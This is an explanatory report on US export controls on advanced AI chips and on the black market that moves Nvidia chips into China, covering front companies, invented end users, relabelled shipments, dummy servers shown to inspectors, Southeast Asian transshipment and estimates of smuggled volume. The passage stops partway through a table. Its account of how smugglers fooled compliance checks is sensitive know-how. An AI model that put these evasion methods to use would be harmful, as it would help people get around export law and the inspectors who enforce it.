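# US chip export controls, the black market for AI chips, and chipmaking in China

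## What the United States restricts, and what it takes to make an AI chip

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, and of the machines used to make these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has since rewritten the restrictions several times. The latest rule came on 16 November 2026, as President Donald Trump left to meet President Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Meanwhile, traders brought restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies used large state subsidies to try to make advanced chips themselves. Did rules meant to limit China's computing power create a smuggling trade and a stronger Chinese chip industry?

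Export controls create the smuggling trade in principle, since nobody needs to smuggle chips that anyone may buy, but the size and importance of that trade are uncertain. The controls' effect on China's chipmaking is harder to determine. China's government issued a national semiconductor policy in 2014, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts, eight years before the first controls on AI chips. The drive to build a domestic industry was therefore already under way, and the dispute is over how much the controls added to it. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, concludes that the controls "have clearly accelerated" a long-standing push for self-reliance, and that progress on holding back China's AI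 and high-end chips has been limited.

### How an AI chip comes to be made

Nvidia, of Santa Clara, California, leads the first step, design. Its engineers lay out the circuit in specialised software, but Nvidia has no chip factory of its own. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, designs its Ascend series of AI chips in much the same way. The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the largest foundry and makes Nvidia's AI chips. SMIC is the largest in mainland China.

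A foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, usually 30 centimetres across. Machines lay down a thin film of material, print a pattern on it and etch away whatever the pattern leaves bare, repeating the process over hundreds of steps until the transistors and the wiring above them are complete. The foundry then cuts the wafer into dies, each a copy of the circuit. The share of dies that work, called the yield, greatly affects the cost of each working chip, because a wafer costs as much to process when its dies are faulty.

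Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process with a number, such as 28nm or 7nm. The number once referred to a measured size but is now only a label. A lower number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a yardstick, has 80 billion transistors and is made with TSMC's 4N process, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a reference page for users of the university's computing cluster.

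Lithography is the step that prints the pattern, and very few companies supply the machines for it. A lithography machine projects light in the shape of the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has blocked their export to China. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, which assesses the controls as of late 2023, says the Netherlands has a virtual monopoly on the most critical production equipment.

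A processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so an AI chip also needs very fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies, wired together vertically, that sits right beside the processor. SK Hynix of South Korea has led this market, ahead of Samsung and the American company Micron. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read from it at 3.35 terabytes per second. HBM, manufacturing capacity and packaging are all now scarce, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

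Packaging joins the processor die to its memory stacks. TSMC also does most of this for Nvidia's chips, mounting the pieces side by side on a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. A server assembler then builds the packaged chips into computers. The largest assembler is Foxconn, which is also Taiwanese. Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange results, so Nvidia lists H100 systems with four or eight chips, joined by links that carry 900 gigabytes per second. A data centre therefore normally buys whole servers, and a trader who wants to move AI chips across a border can either move the servers whole or take them apart.

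The United States can control this chain because one company does most of the work at several steps, and nearly all of these companies are in the United States or in places that depend on it for their security. But most of the physical work happens abroad, so a US rule that applied only within the country would not cover it.

### Chips, machines and named companies

BIS controls finished chips, the machines and parts used to make them, and sales to particular companies. Formally, the controls require exporters to apply for a licence rather than banning exports. BIS announces in advance whether it will presume approval, presume denial, or decide case by case. For advanced AI chips bound for China, it presumed denial from the start, which in practice came close to a ban. In January 2026, BIS moved the class of chips that includes Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review.

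The controls on finished chips, which began in October 2022, require a licence for any chip that exceeds a certain speed, regardless of who makes it or how the buyer intends to use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) soon found that the buyer's location was a weak test, since a Chinese company could buy through a subsidiary in another country. In October 2023, BIS therefore extended the licence requirement to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). BIS restated this requirement on 31 May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

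Controls on chipmaking equipment work in two ways. BIS lists particular kinds of machine, and it also controls by use, so that a part too ordinary to appear on any list still needs a licence if it is going to an advanced chip factory in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out which factories count as advanced:

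- those making processors and other logic chips at 16nm, 14nm or below, with transistors that stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it;
- those making DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, at 18nm half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated lines) or less;
- those making NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, with 128 layers or more.

Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories above these lines face a presumption of denial, while BIS decides case by case on factories owned by multinational companies. The same rule bars American engineers from helping to develop or produce chips at such plants without a licence, even if no American goods are involved. In December 2024 BIS added controls on 24 types of machine, 3 types of software tool, and HBM.

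BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that may not receive listed goods without a licence. It added Huawei in 2019, three years before the first rule on AI chips. It added 13 entities in October 2023, comprising two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, and another 140 in December 2024, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies. The list has a weakness in that a company can easily change its name. An executive at a chip-equipment company, quoted by CSIS, complained of Chinese customers who traded under one name in one quarter and another in the next. In September 2025 BIS tried to deal with part of this problem by extending the listings automatically to affiliates of listed companies, but it then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

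The controls on finished chips make smuggling them profitable. The controls on chipmaking machines and the list of restricted companies limit China's own chip industry, because its factories need those machines and its leading companies are on the list.

### How the rules reach goods made abroad

A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Shanghai never passes through the United States, but BIS claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a product made abroad counts as American for licensing purposes if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software.

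The version for AI chips has two tests, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* calls product scope and destination scope, and an item must meet both. Suppose a Chinese company designs a fast AI chip and orders it from TSMC. The chip falls within the product scope because its performance is above the threshold and TSMC's factories use American machines from suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. It also meets the destination scope, which covers where the chip is going. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to deliver the chip from its factory in Taiwan. The rule is stricter for certain companies on the Entity List, and a foundry needs a licence to send them any such chips.

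A foundry often can't tell what a chip is for or who is behind an order. To address this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published a due-diligence rule on 16 January 2025. The rule requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is on an approved list or other evidence rebuts the presumption.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the same logic to chipmaking machines in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Certain foreign-made chipmaking tools now fall under US rules if the seller knows they are going to China, or knows that one of a designated group of companies on a US restricted list is involved. BIS also dropped the usual allowance for small amounts of American content, so a single American chip inside one of these tools is enough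 to bring it under the rules. This makes the rules very broad, because modern machines contain many chips. But BIS exempted exports from certain countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, so decisions about exports by the most important foreign toolmakers are left to their own governments.

In late 2023 CSIS found the allied response to the American controls piecemeal. Japan required licences to export 23 types of technology but did not single out China, the Dutch controls covered a small number of products, and neither country claimed authority over goods made elsewhere in the way the United States does.

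### Measuring a chip

To control chips by performance BIS needs a number that a manufacturer cannot easily game. The one it uses is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate takes two numbers, multiplies them and adds the result to a third, and running an AI model consists mostly of doing this over and over. The 2 is there because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. So for most purposes TPP is the data-sheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each number processed.

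TPP includes the bit length because every AI chip can process shorter, less precise numbers more quickly. A chip will typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length makes the two figures comparable. The 2023 rule sets the threshold at a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

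Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the fastest version of the H100, but that figure is "with sparsity", according to the University of Tübingen page. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips over zeros in suitably prepared data, which doubles its nominal speed. The rule counts only dense operations, which don't use the shortcut, so the figure to use is half the advertised one, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, about 3.3 times the threshold. The 16-bit speed is about 990 trillion without sparsity (1,979 trillion with it), and multiplying 990 by 16 gives about the same TPP. Using the advertised speed would give nearly 32,000, twice the correct figure.

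Chipmakers could get around a limit on speed per chip by selling more chips that are each a little slower, so BIS added a second test in October 2023. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres, and a chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density is 5.92 or more. To stay under that density, a chip just below 4,800 TPP needs a die of more than 810 square millimetres, about the size of the H100's 814, yet it has less than a third of the H100's performance. Even then the chip lands in a middle band, where the exporter must notify BIS and BIS has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

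In the same revision, BIS dropped an ineffective test of how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were fast at both computing and exchanging data, and Nvidia had released versions for China that computed just as fast but had slower links.

TPP does not measure memory, though. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 revision, with a low TPP but fast HBM. Fast memory matters a lot for running finished models, as opposed to training them. BIS has since begun to measure memory bandwidth as well. Its January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

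### The rules in order

The controls have been loosened at times as well as tightened. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also covered the weights (the learned parameters) of certain advanced AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule formally remained in place until BIS rescinded most of it in November 2026, and in the meantime exporters were unsure which parts still applied. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, recounts this history and describes a long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts".

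| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List; American suppliers need a licence to sell to it |
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and on equipment for advanced chip factories in China |
| October 2023 | Performance density replaces the test of chip-to-chip links; licences cover Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere |
| December 2024 | Controls on 24 more types of machine and on HBM; 140 additions to the Entity List |
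| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforces; due-diligence rule for foundries |
| April 2025 | BIS tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| July 2025 | The administration tells Nvidia that it will grant H20 licences |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale, and for chips going to five more countries |

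The April and July 2025 entries are licensing decisions about a single chip, not published regulations, but they changed what Chinese companies could buy as much as some of the regulations did.

The equipment controls of October 2022 took effect on the day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced them, and the chip controls took effect two weeks later. Companies complained that they had no time to prepare. BIS replied in its 2023 text that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

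### What BIS wants the controls to do

In October 2022 BIS said it aimed to restrict China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips used in military applications". It was concerned about their use for weapons of mass destruction, faster military planning, autonomous military systems and surveillance that violates human rights. AI mattered because advanced models, trained on advanced chips, could improve all of these. BIS wanted to focus the controls on a few key technologies, without undercutting American technology leadership or interfering unduly with trade. Officials called this approach "small yard, high fence".

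BIS heard almost immediately that the controls would help Chinese chipmakers. In a public comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage, and that it intended to keep the controls as focused as it could. It did not say how it would determine whether the warning was coming true.

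By December 2024 the controls were also aimed at China's chip industry itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave that month's package of controls two primary objectives: slowing China's development of advanced AI with military uses, and "impairing the PRC's development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". The second objective is broader than the 2022 wording, because an ecosystem includes toolmakers and investors as well as the factories that make high-end chips. It is also the objective for which a stronger Chinese chip industry would most plainly be a failure.

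The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives yet another rationale, which is to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. Sales of H200-class chips to China may go ahead if American customers do not have to wait longer for theirs, and if shipments of a product to China stay at or below half of what the United States itself receives. BIS writes that these conditions are meant to ensure that the buyer country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, which is a much less demanding goal than keeping the chips out of China.

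## How restricted chips reach buyers in China

Chinese companies can seldom buy Nvidia's fastest chips lawfully, and many pay a large premium to get them by other means. Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch tabulated deals that journalists reported in 2024 and 2025. One trader reportedly sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, when the maker's price was about $50 million. Another sold 4,800 for $230 million, against a maker's price of $180 million. A broker who calls himself William arranged an order of 2,400 for $120 million. All three deals come to roughly $50,000 a chip. The mark-ups differ mostly because the maker's price was about $25,000 a chip in the first deal and $37,500 in the second.

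Court papers show that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who later pleaded guilty to smuggling, agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for around $160 million, The Wire China reported. That is a US price of about $23,000 a chip. These are scattered deals for different models, and some of the figures come from the traders themselves, so they show the rough size of the price gap but not how it changed from month to month.

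The prospect of large profits has attracted people with no background in chips. In March 2024 Matthew Kelly, a marketing executive from New York, allegedly drafted a pitch to possible partners that called the business "lucrative" and promised millions in profit on each order, Gerut reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026). His associate Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly replied within half an hour: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

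Some of the buyers are public institutions. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, searched Chinese government documents and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of multimillion-dollar contracts with sellers that had no credentials for the trade. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. But William's $120 million order, from a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, was for more than forty times as many chips. Commercial demand probably accounts for most of the trade, although American prosecutors tend to emphasise military uses.

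Selling restricted chips inside China is legal, because the export controls are American law and no Chinese law forbids the resale. China's government also rejects the controls in principle. A shop in Shenzhen can therefore advertise the chips, sign contracts for them and talk to reporters. Getting the chips into China breaks American law, so public information about how they leave the legal supply chain comes mostly from American court records, while information about their resale comes mostly from journalists in China.

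### Buying through a front company

Nvidia and the server makers that use its chips will not knowingly sell to a forbidden buyer, so a smuggler needs a company that can order without arousing suspicion. Florida prosecutors allege that four defendants used Janford Realtor LLC, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal. Its two owners and a third defendant allegedly found customers in China and ordered chips in Janford's name, as Gerut reported in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (2025). The fourth, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied the chips through his electronics company in Alabama. OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reports that Raymond's company had acquired the hardware legally and puts the transactions at about $3.89 million.

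One advantage of buying chips inside the United States is that a domestic sale needs no export licence. Lenovo described its deal with Hsu's company, Hao Global, as "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. That alone does not put the chips in China, but the original seller can no longer see where they go.

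A front company hides the customer's name better than it hides where its money comes from. The US attorney in Houston told reporters that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025), yet it received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. Some of the money came from a logistics company in Hong Kong. Prosecutors describe something similar in the case of Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer in southern California. Two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly sent EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). Shipping companies normally carry computers for customers, so it is odd for them to buy computers on that scale.

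### Naming a false user

Sellers of AI servers ask who will use them and where, so the front company needs a plausible answer. Kelly, Zheng and a third man, Tommy Shad English, allegedly invented users in Thailand and faked certificates to match. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million from a California hardware company, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Of those servers, 600 held chips that needed a licence for export to China. A company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed.

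The men's messages suggest they thought a compliance department would look for a legitimate-looking website, with pitch decks and financial records. Kelly allegedly remarked that another company had these, and English replied that he had faked such things weeks earlier. Gerut does not explain what gave them away, but $170 million is a very large first order from an unknown buyer. The schemes that allegedly succeeded on that scale had a more convincing customer or help from inside the seller.

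Smugglers can also disguise the goods. Hsu admitted to a scheme that falsified shipping documents to hide the chips and their recipients. In a related case, prosecutors allege that workers for Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, removed Nvidia's labels in American warehouses and replaced them with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". Shipping papers then allegedly classified the chips as generic computer parts, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

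A customs officer who reads only the form would see no reason to stop a shipment, but in this case federal agents detained goods. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly directed discussions about what story to tell to get the goods released. Investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash across the whole operation.

### The detour through Southeast Asia

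The chips then go to a country where the sale looks ordinary. Lui's servers allegedly passed through Malaysia and Singapore, and Janford's chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Until BIS changed the rules in November 2026, exporters generally did not need a licence to send AI chips to these countries. In one Los Angeles case, the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia or Singapore therefore looked valid when the goods left the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Sending goods through a third country to a known buyer in China still counts as an export to China, so the offence begins when they leave the United States without a licence. The charges against Lui include outbound smuggling. False papers hide the offence at that point, and by the time the goods move on to China, American customs officers can no longer stop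 them.

C4ADS searched other countries' trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, which is about the price of one server. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. So this looks like a steady trickle of small consignments. But C4ADS could count only chips that the records named explicitly, so its method is most likely to miss the most careful traders. It would not have found a shipment labelled "SANDKYAN" and declared as computer parts, for example.

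American investigators have stopped some goods before they left the country. Janford's group allegedly got 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement then disrupted the third and fourth shipments, which together included ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200s.

### Dummy servers and the Super Micro case

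The largest alleged scheme combined all these methods and added fake hardware. It concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker they call a "fixer". The allegations appear in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

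According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly gave Super Micro's compliance staff false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

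Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically trace at least $510 million of that to China, all from a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much reached China. Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China, so Epoch treats any amount between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion as possible.

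The defendants allegedly used thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real ones, to hide from warehouse inspectors that the real servers had gone to China. In August 2025, Super Micro's own compliance team visited and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. That December, before an inspection by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions. This trick could defeat a count of boxes and serial numbers, but it would have been harder to fool inspectors who switched on a few of the servers.

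Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes gives 12 November as the date of the plea agreement, which requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. The plea covers four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. It establishes Sun's part in the scheme but doesn't settle the charges against Liaw and Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme, as Constantin reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

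Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung also indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a chip of the later Blackwell generation. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. The accused reportedly include Nvidia employees (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*). If prosecutors in New York and Keelung are right, some of the people who were meant to be selling lawfully helped restricted chips reach China.

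### Where the criminal cases stand

Most of these cases have not reached trial, and everything in the table is an allegation except where a defendant has pleaded guilty. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the charges against Lui, and the department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced those in the Janford case. Its *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes a further case, against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, over tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips allegedly sent to China from the Los Angeles area.

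| Case | Goods and period | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: Liaw, Chang and Sun | About $2.5 billion of servers bought in 2024 and 2025; at least $510 million expressly traced to China | Sun pleaded guilty, sentencing on 8 September 2027; Liaw pleaded not guilty, due in court on 3 May 2027; Chang at large |
| EarthMade: Lui | More than $300 million of servers, 2023 to 2024 | Arrest on 1 October 2026; charges of conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money |
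| Hao Global: Hsu | At least $160 million of chips exported or attempted, October 2024 to May 2025 | Hsu and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025; sentencing set for 18 February 2026 |
| Gong and Yuan | Relabelled Nvidia chips, in the same investigation as Hao Global | Arrests in late 2025; both in custody that December |
| Janford: Ho, Li, Chen and Raymond | 400 A100s shipped, October 2024 to January 2025; two later shipments stopped | Arrests in November 2025 |
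| English, Kelly and Zheng | Failed orders, one of them for $170 million in October 2023 | Charges in March 2026; Zheng held without bail |
| Geng and Yang | Tens of millions of dollars of chips | Arrests on a criminal complaint |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers | Indictment of nine people on 24 August 2026 |

The sums are not comparable because some are the value of goods that prosecutors say reached China, while others include failed attempts. Hsu's sum includes both. The order with Lenovo was for more than 7,000 chips, but Epoch lists 1,776 H100s as having reached China, based on the plea agreement.

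### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has drawn suspicion because Nvidia counted fewer chips at its sites than the company had imported. Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and reportedly became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia within about two years. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of equipment, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch quotes. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 chips. Epoch values the remaining chips, about 50,000 or more than a third of the total, at roughly $1.7 billion.

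C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control a company, behind any holding companies) who may have ties to China. Epoch reports that Megaspeed's chief executive is also under scrutiny for close ties to China. The unclear ownership matters because, under the October 2023 rule, a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were Chinese, the imports could have broken the rules even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

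None of this proves that 50,000 chips went to China. Equipment can sit in storage or in transit, a company can resell it lawfully, and an inspection can miss a site. Epoch therefore gives Megaspeed a much wider range of uncertainty than Super Micro, with zero diverted chips as the lower bound. The indictment in the Super Micro case is also stronger evidence than the press reports about Megaspeed. Megaspeed appears to be a different company from Company-1 in the Super Micro indictment, so the two sets of servers should not overlap.

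Megaspeed would be a very convenient customer for a smuggler because a cloud company, unlike Janford Realtor, has a legitimate reason to buy thousands of chips. Chinese customers are also generally allowed to rent chips that stay in data centres abroad, so having many Chinese clients does not prove that a provider is involved in smuggling.

### The market inside China

Once restricted chips are in China, they are sold openly. In 2024 the sellers ranged from people with a few chips to brokers who could equip a small data centre. In July of that year The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Many offered dozens of chips a month. In August The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, and spoke to 11. One vendor told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described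 a single order of 2,000. Epoch, which summarises both investigations, also lists a college student who brought in six A100s.

A year later, in July 2025, the Financial Times reported trade on a larger scale, with sales of $1 billion or more in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that April. It based this figure on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of the total. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* says the paper's reporters saw middlemen, data-centre operators, and complete server racks advertised on Chinese social media, with the logos of Super Micro and the Taiwanese company ASUS on the boxes. Both companies denied knowing how their products had got there, and the Financial Times did not allege that they were involved.

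The B200, a Blackwell chip well ahead of anything Nvidia could lawfully sell in China, was the most sought-after chip and, according to the reporting Epoch cites, also the most widely available. That availability is surprising for a banned product that had only recently gone on sale. The Super Micro allegations may explain it, since prosecutors say the defendants sent $510 million of servers to China during the same spring. The Financial Times may well have counted some of those servers, but Epoch could not establish how many, so adding the two sums would risk counting the same chips twice.

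Events in 2025 also fit the simple explanation that smuggling grows when lawful supply shrinks, though the three months from April to July are a short period to judge from. After Washington began to require a licence for the H20 in April, buyers who had been getting chips lawfully had to look elsewhere. When the administration relented in July, demand on the grey market appeared to fall. China's government then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether the grey market recovered.

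### What buyers give up

Nvidia told Fortune in May 2026 that it provides no service or support for diverted systems and that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure". In 2025, it told the Financial Times that it had no evidence of any diversion and that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically".

Large AI systems have many parts that can fail, and training a model on thousands of linked chips depends on keeping nearly all of them running. A buyer without a warranty has to find spare parts and someone who can fit them. This should matter less to a university with a handful of chips than to a company that wants to train a large model.

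Yet Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, since it wants permission to sell in China and gains nothing from admitting that smuggled chips work well. Buyers have kept paying about $50,000 for chips that cost half as much elsewhere, so they must expect to get a lot of use from them. The line between supported and unsupported customers has not always been clear, either. William's $120 million order was so large that it triggered a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed.

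Unreliable supply may be the bigger problem. A company planning a large cluster wants thousands of matching chips by a certain date, but a smuggler depends on front companies that investigators may close and shipments that they may seize. Hao Global's order was big enough for a sizeable data centre, but only about a quarter of the chips arrived, if Epoch's reading of the plea agreement is right.

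## How many chips have been smuggled

No official count of smuggled chips is public, so researchers extrapolate from court cases and press reports. The fullest estimate is Epoch AI's, from April 2026. Its central figure is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch compares chips by dense 8-bit speed, so a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an A100 as a little under a third of one. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

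### Two ends of one trade

Researchers can count smuggled chips as they leave the legal supply chain, using cases against exporters, or as they reach users in China, using reporting on sellers there. If both counts were complete, they would differ only by the chips that were in transit or had been seized. Some Chinese companies buy chips for themselves through a front company, so no real sale takes place in China. Epoch AI counts the transfer from the front company to its owner as the resale, which keeps the two totals comparable.

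Both counts are far from complete. Exporters have strong reasons to hide their activity. Sellers in China trade openly, but reporters see few of their transactions, and the sellers may exaggerate the rest.

### From alleged cases to a total

On the export side, Epoch AI lists twelve alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together nearly nine tenths of the total. The next largest case, involving the Singapore cloud company Aperia, accounts for 10,000.

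Epoch then discounts the list to account for uncertainty. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate overall, with a range of 61% to 94%. Finally, it divides the result by a detection rate, with a median of about 25%, to account for undiscovered smuggling.

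Epoch does this with a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the total and repeats the process many times. A hand calculation with middle values comes close to the same answer:

- Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 = 105,750
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 = 55,500
- All other cases, in full: 30,000
- Sum: 191,250
- After the discount for accuracy: 191,250 × 0.8 = 153,000
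- After scaling up for undiscovered smuggling: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000

The simulation's median for this side is about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The hand calculation may be higher because it counts the smaller cases in full, while Epoch allows for some doubt about each one.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption changed | Low result | High result |
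|---|---|---|
| Detection rate: 60% or 10% | 255,000 | 1,530,000 |
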